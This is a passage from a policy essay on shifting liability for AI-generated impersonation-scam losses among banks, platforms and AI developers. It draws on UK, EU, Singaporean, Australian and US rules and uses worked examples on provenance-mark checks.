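India's rule can expose a platform to claims from a deepfake's victims, but each victim still has to sue and win. The chip-card rule moved losses without lawsuits because card payments met five conditions: the loss could be measured, one party paid it by default, a rule-maker could bind both sides, records showed who had complied, and disputes could be decided cheaply.

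Most harm from AI-generated media fails the first condition because bank statements don't record the loss from a humiliating picture or a misled electorate. The closest match to card fraud is the impersonation scam, in which a scammer uses a fake of a trusted person to persuade someone to send money.

| Condition | Chip cards | Impersonation scams using AI media |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable loss | The disputed payment | The payment the victim sent |
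| Default payer | Usually the issuer | Usually the victim, but banks in the UK |
| Rule-maker for both sides | The card network | Only a government could bind developers, platforms and banks |
| Record of compliance | Chip data in the payment message | A mark in the file, if it survives, and the platform's logs |
| Cheap adjudication | Chargeback | A claims system between firms or an ombudsman, where one exists |

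Payment firms already count scam losses. The EBA put all payment fraud in the EEA at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, though its categories do not separate out scams that used AI. A body that could set the liability rule is harder to identify. C2PA can write a technical standard, but it has no contracts with victims' banks and no power to move a loss from one company to another.

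Several governments have recently changed who repays scam victims. These rules create some of the missing conditions for a liability shift for AI-generated media, though they do not depend on provenance marks.

### Britain's split between banks

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending a bank transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the procedure. The victim reports the scam to their own bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay the refund, and then collects half of it from the receiving bank. It can pause this period if it needs more information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business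 day.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, and it can deduct up to £100 from each claim. Neither rule applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The maximum refund is £85,000. The regulator had planned a maximum of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The scheme doesn't cover international payments or payments to crypto exchanges.

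Under an earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank generally paid, rather than the receiving bank, which held the account the criminal was using. Banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other banks, excluding one that offered its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%. The new rule therefore gave every receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals were using.

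Frontier Economics found that APP scam losses in the first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks repaid rose from 54% to 65%. For every £100 that victims lost before the rule, they now lost about £79, and banks repaid

£79 × 0.65 ≈ £51

compared with £54 before. Banks' total refunds thus hardly changed, while the losses left with victims fell from £46 to about £28. Banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million.

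The rule reached all banks at once, like the US chip-card shift, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Fraud fell most at banks where the rate had been highest, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the incentive worked. But unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, which weakens this evidence. Some scammers may also have switched to payments the rule does not cover. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a slide presentation, reports that losses from international APP scams rose by £39 million a year. If displacement caused all of that rise, the net fall in scam losses would be only £34 million, less than the banks' extra costs. But scams might have grown without the rule.

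UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes that fraud fell and found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts scams when banks close the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when the victim pays. UK Finance's 2025 figure therefore includes older scams, and Frontier Economics' first-year figures miss investment and romance scams that victims had not yet noticed. Neither series shows how much long-running fraud the rule prevented.

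In the rule's first 18 months, banks repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a December 2026 consultation on changes to the rule.

UK Finance also complains that only banks repay victims, although most scams begin online or by phone. UK Finance represents the companies that pay, but its complaint has merit. A social network that runs a scammer's advertisement is in much the same position as a receiving bank before 2024, because it could help stop the scam but bears none of the loss.

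### Platforms in the EU's payment rules

Under the agreed text of the EU's new payment services regulation, a platform would be liable to a bank that has refunded a scam victim if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. The victim deals only with the bank, which settles with the platform separately. Platforms will also have to verify that financial advertisers hold the necessary authorisation, according to *More protection when making payments* by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

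This is the existing rule closest to a liability shift for scam content, but it depends on a warning rather than a technical standard. A platform owes nothing for an advertisement that nobody has reported, so the first victims or their banks bear the losses.

The bank's own duty to refund is narrower than in Britain. The Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) requires a bank to suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank lets the payment through, the customer bears no loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank must prove it met this duty. An unusual payment does not by itself count as suspicious, and a victim may not get a refund if the bank had no reason to suspect fraud.

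The text also offers a model for holding technology suppliers liable. Companies that fail to provide the services banks and merchants need to authenticate customers would owe compensation in proportion to the failure, up to the amount of the payment. A similar cap would let an AI developer or a detector company estimate its exposure in advance.

A recent judgment shows how a victim can be paid before companies settle who is liable. A Polish bank customer entered her login details on a fake bank website, and the thief took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Payment services* (2026) states that the bank had to refund her first, normally by the end of the next business day, and could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. A bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects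 the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. The judgment covers payments that the customer did not authorise, so it does not help someone who is persuaded by a deepfake to send money.

The new regulation has produced no results because it is not yet law. EU governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted a few days later that Parliament still had to vote again.

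### Fixed duties in Singapore and reasonable steps in Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns liability for scam losses in a fixed order. A bank that failed one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed one of its own, such as blocking text messages from unauthorised senders, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

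Specific duties make it easy to decide who pays, much as the presence of a chip terminal did. But the framework covers only phishing, in which the scammer obtains the victim's login details and makes the payment. It excludes scams in which victims send the money themselves, and it places no liability on social networks. Most deepfake investment scams therefore fall outside it.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more companies but is less precise. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that banks, phone companies and major digital platforms would be the first sectors covered. Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from the financial regulator ASIC. A single ombudsman will handle complaints against all three sectors, so victims can complain without first working out which company to pursue.

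The central test in Australia's scams prevention framework is whether a company took "reasonable steps" against scams (Financier Worldwide, *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*). Industry codes will add detail. A flexible test can keep up with new kinds of scam, but each dispute may need evidence about what was reasonable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that each breach can cost up to A$50 million and that victims can sue for damages.

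The government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, to avoid a full investigation of small claims. An investigation costing A$1,000, for example, would equal half of a A$2,000 loss. The proposal was still out for consultation in mid-2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026).

### A four-cell rule for impersonation scams

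Under a provenance rule modeled on these laws, the victim's bank could refund the victim first and then seek to recover the money from another company. Paid advertising is a sensible place to start because the platform knows its customer, earns money from the content and can inspect it before publishing it.

The rule must define a check, because a mark shows only that AI made or altered an advertisement, and plenty of honest businesses use AI. Suppose the platform has to read standard provenance marks before an advertisement runs. If a marked advertisement appears to show a real person asking for money or promoting an investment, the platform holds it until the advertiser proves that the person agreed. A rule modelled on chip cards would then assign the loss like this:

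| | Platform does not check | Platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not mark | Bank pays | Developer pays |
| Developer marks | Platform pays | Bank pays |

Copying the card rule this closely would bring back the bootstrapping problem. Suppose marking and checking each cost 1 and together prevent a loss of 4, but neither prevents any loss alone. Suppose also that investigators can always identify the developer. The next table lists the developer's result first.

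| | Platform does not check | Platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not mark | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| Developer marks | −1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If both companies act, each has a reason to continue, because it would owe 4 if it stopped. But if neither acts, the bank pays for the loss, and a company that started acting alone would only add a cost of 1. Both companies are also better off when neither acts than when both do. The card rule avoided this problem because issuers already paid for fraud and could escape the loss by adopting chips first. A victim's bank has no similar way out, because it cannot mark a deepfake or check an advertisement on someone else's platform.

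One solution is to split the loss between the developer and the platform when neither acts. Each would then owe 2 and would rather spend 1 on its own part, whatever the other did. Another is to require developers to mark their output, as the EU and California now do. The platform then has to choose between owing 4 and spending 1 on a check.

### Proving who failed to act

The second solution is more practical because a platform's failure is easier to prove than a developer's. Suppose a customer loses $20,000 after seeing a fake video of a prime minister in an advertisement. The bank refunds the customer and asks the platform for the file as the advertiser uploaded it. An independent laboratory finds a valid mark in the file. If the platform cannot show that it read the mark and held the advertisement, it repays the bank.

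The platform controls most of this evidence, just as British banks controlled the records in disputes over PINs. A platform that strips metadata and deletes the original could claim that the file arrived without a mark. The rule should require platforms to keep the original file, or at least its manifest and the result of the check, for as long as banks can bring claims. A platform that lacks the record should lose the dispute. The EU's payment text similarly makes banks prove that they did not ignore signs of fraud.

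Platforms might argue that they are not at fault when a mark disappears. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports that industry representatives told California legislators that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons". This defence is good if the mark was lost before the upload, but poor if the platform's own compression removed it, since the platform could have read the mark before compressing the file.

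An unmarked file gives investigators much less evidence of its source. A mark can be missing for many reasons besides a developer's failure, and some fakes are edited recordings that never involved a generative AI system. Developers' logs might identify the source, but investigators would have to ask many companies to search them, and a company that ignores a marking duty is unlikely to keep helpful records. Software can estimate which model made a picture, but that estimate is weak grounds for holding a developer liable for a large sum.

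Courts have faced a similar problem with medicines. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES sue several manufacturers when they could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its market share. Applied to unmarked deepfakes, that approach would make developers that mark their output pay for the failures of those that do not. Because marking would not reduce a developer's liability, the rule would give developers no reason to start.

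Direct liability can still work in a few cases, for example when a platform's own generator produced an advertisement and the account history shows it. For other unmarked files, a regulator can test the developer's product without knowing which scams the product helped to make. Penalties for failing the test would replace liability for particular losses.

Putting liability only on platforms creates a conflict of interest for companies such as Google and Meta, which both develop AI and run platforms. Each durable mark they add to their own AI output could expose their platforms to liability if they ignore it. These companies also help write C2PA's standard, so a regulator should not let them decide on their own which marks count.

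### A $10 million example

Suppose victims lose $10 million a year to AI-made advertisements on a platform that does not check for marks. Scammers make 40% of these advertisements, by value of losses, with tools that add marks, and half of those marks survive until upload. The platform would owe

$10 million × 0.40 × 0.50 = $2 million

A check that costs $1.5 million a year would therefore save the platform a net $500,000. If scammers switch tools and the 40% falls to 20%, the platform would owe only $1 million without the check, which is less than the check costs.

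More generally, let L be total losses, a the share that involves marking tools, r the share of marks that survive, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

a × r × L > c

Here that means a × r must exceed 15%, so more durable marks can make up for scammers who switch tools. Nemecek and colleagues tested durability across media by altering watermarked samples in ordinary ways, such as compressing images, changing the speed of audio and paraphrasing text. The watermark remained detectable in 19 of 20 altered images and videos but in only 1 of 20 altered texts and audio clips. They began with five outputs for each medium, so these rates are very uncertain.

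| Case | Share from marking tools | Marks that survive | Platform would owe | Does a $1.5 million check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | $2 million | Yes |
| Scammers switch tools | 20% | 50% | $1 million | No |
| Scammers switch, but marks are durable | 20% | 95% | $1.9 million | Yes |
| Marks are fragile | 40% | 5% | $0.2 million | No |

Based on these figures, the rule suits pictures and video far better than cloned voices. A cloned voice in a phone call would also never pass through a platform's advertising check.

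Whether checking remains worthwhile for the platform also depends on why scammers switch tools. If they switch only because this platform has started checking, it would still owe $2 million without the check, so checking remains worthwhile. Checking is no longer worthwhile when scammers have switched for some other reason, such as checks on rival platforms or better open-weight models.

A check can also save the platform money but cost more than the losses it prevents. The platform avoids the $2 million charge by checking, even if scammers return with unmarked advertisements. If they recover half of the blocked money that way, the platform has spent $1.5 million to prevent $1 million of losses. Chip cards raised the same problem when fraud moved to places that chips did not protect. Before it imposes the rule, a government should therefore estimate how many scammers would switch to unmarked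 advertisements, and it should measure total scam losses afterwards.

### Harms without a price

The rule does nothing for most victims of sexual deepfakes, because they have no payment to recover. A legislature could set a fixed sum for each picture, as US copyright law does for the removal of ownership information, but liability still shouldn't depend on a missing or ignored mark. These victims most need quick removal, whether or not the file has a mark. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 takes that approach, giving platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the person shown.

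Election deepfakes are even harder to fit into a liability rule, because the harm is spread across voters who may not know that a fake influenced them, and no bank has a record of it. A rule that reassigns a measured loss therefore cannot cover them, although duties to label content or preserve marks can still apply.

### False matches and over-removal

A false match could make a platform pay for a mark that was never there. Watermark detectors produced more false alarms than correct ones in the earlier example of a million documents, because very few of those documents carried a mark. Disputes about scams would start from a different mix. Suppose banks submit 1,000 advertisements, of which 20% carry a surviving mark, as in the $10 million example. A detector that catches 90% of marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files would give

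180 correct matches / (180 + 0.8 false matches) ≈ 99.6%

That is accurate enough for a system that settles money claims between companies, especially if a second laboratory can repeat the test. Signed metadata would give stronger evidence where it survives.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the platform scans every advertisement before it runs, since most advertisements are honest. A mistake does less harm at that stage, because the advertiser only has to answer a question. The harm would grow if platforms banned every marked advertisement to avoid the work of questioning advertisers. Honest businesses would then have a reason to remove marks or choose tools that don't add them.

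A full defence for platforms that check would reduce this danger. A platform would owe nothing for a scam that passed a proper check, just as a merchant with a chip terminal did not pay for counterfeit fraud, so it would have little to gain from banning marked advertisements altogether. However, banks would keep paying for the scams that get through.

### Limits in US law

US law lacks the first step of this scheme because it does not generally require banks to refund payments that customers were tricked into making. Congress or a regulator would have to create that requirement before banks had any refunds to recover from platforms.

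Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the next obstacle, because it bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down the California law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. A state rule that made platforms pay for running scam advertisements would probably face the same objection.

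A state could try to base liability on the platform's deletion of a mark. That argument is better because the platform, not the advertiser, deleted the mark, but the bank would have to show that the deletion caused the loss. Congress could instead write an exception to section 230, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018. AI developers have a weaker claim to protection under section 230 because it does not cover content that a company helps create, though how far that principle applies to AI output is disputed.

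The First Amendment also limits the liability lawmakers can impose. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let a bookseller be punished for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. If booksellers could be punished this way, they would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Holding a social network strictly liable for every deepfake it hosts would raise the same concern.

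The advertising rule is easier to defend. Fraudulent advertising has no constitutional protection, and courts have upheld duties to disclose plain facts in commercial advertising. The platform would be liable for ignoring a mark it could read, so the rule comes closer to requiring knowledge than strict liability does. A rule that covered political posts or satire would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

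In Europe, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. A duty to check only for provenance marks in paid advertisements would be less likely to conflict with that rule than a duty to search all posts for fraud.

### Audits, insurance and gatekeepers

Other ways to enforce marking require different evidence, and not all of them compensate anyone.

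| Approach | What someone must prove | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|
| Platform liability | The platform ignored a readable mark in a particular scam | The victim's bank |
| Audit with penalties | The developer's product fails a marking test | Usually the state |
| Insurance or a levy | The company's risk or audit result | The insured company, or a fund for victims and banks |
| Gatekeeper condition | The product fails the gatekeeper's test | Nobody |

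Audits suit developers because an auditor can use the product and see whether its output carries a mark. If a product leaves 5% of its output unmarked, the chance of finding at least one unmarked file in a random sample of 60 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

An auditor can generate sixty pictures at little cost, whereas tracing one unmarked scam video to its source may be impossible. The auditor has to sample different versions and settings, because otherwise a company could mark the output of its main product and neglect the rest.

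Nemecek and colleagues propose a system in which a public body sets technical requirements, independent laboratories test products, and regulators penalise failures. US rules for cryptographic products already work this way. Accredited private laboratories test the products, the standards agency NIST validates the results, and federal buyers use its public list of validated products. A similar system for watermarks would need a threshold for how much editing a mark must survive, which no regulator has yet set. Without that threshold, a developer can pass an audit with a mark that disappears in ordinary use.

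Even if the penalty outweighed lost sales, audits would not cover altered open-weight models, and the victim would still bear the loss.

Insurance can support platform liability but not replace it, because platforms need this insurance only if they can be held liable. In the $10 million example, an insurer could charge a lower premium to a platform that checks, but the discount would have to exceed the check's $1.5 million cost for checking to save the platform money. If the insurer could not verify which platforms check and charged them all the same premium, the insurance would remove the reason to check. Insurers would also need several years of claims data before they could price the risk well.

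A compulsory levy could cover the $8 million that platforms would not owe in that example. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to the use of their products, with a discount for those that pass an audit. The fund would compensate banks or victims without tracing each file. Careful developers would still pay something for scams made with other companies' tools, which is unfair. A volunteer who publishes an open-weight model may also have no income to tax.

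Gatekeepers could act sooner because they need no new law. Apple and Google could test whether image generators mark their output before admitting them to their app stores. These tests would cover small apps, which rarely marked their output in the 2025 audit and which regulators may never inspect. Advertising platforms could require the same marking from companies that supply tools to advertisers.

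As with email authentication, a gatekeeper might require only the minimum. App stores also earn money from the apps they would exclude, and their owners sell competing AI products. A public test standard would make it harder for the stores to apply the condition only to rivals. Users could still run open-weight models outside the stores, however.
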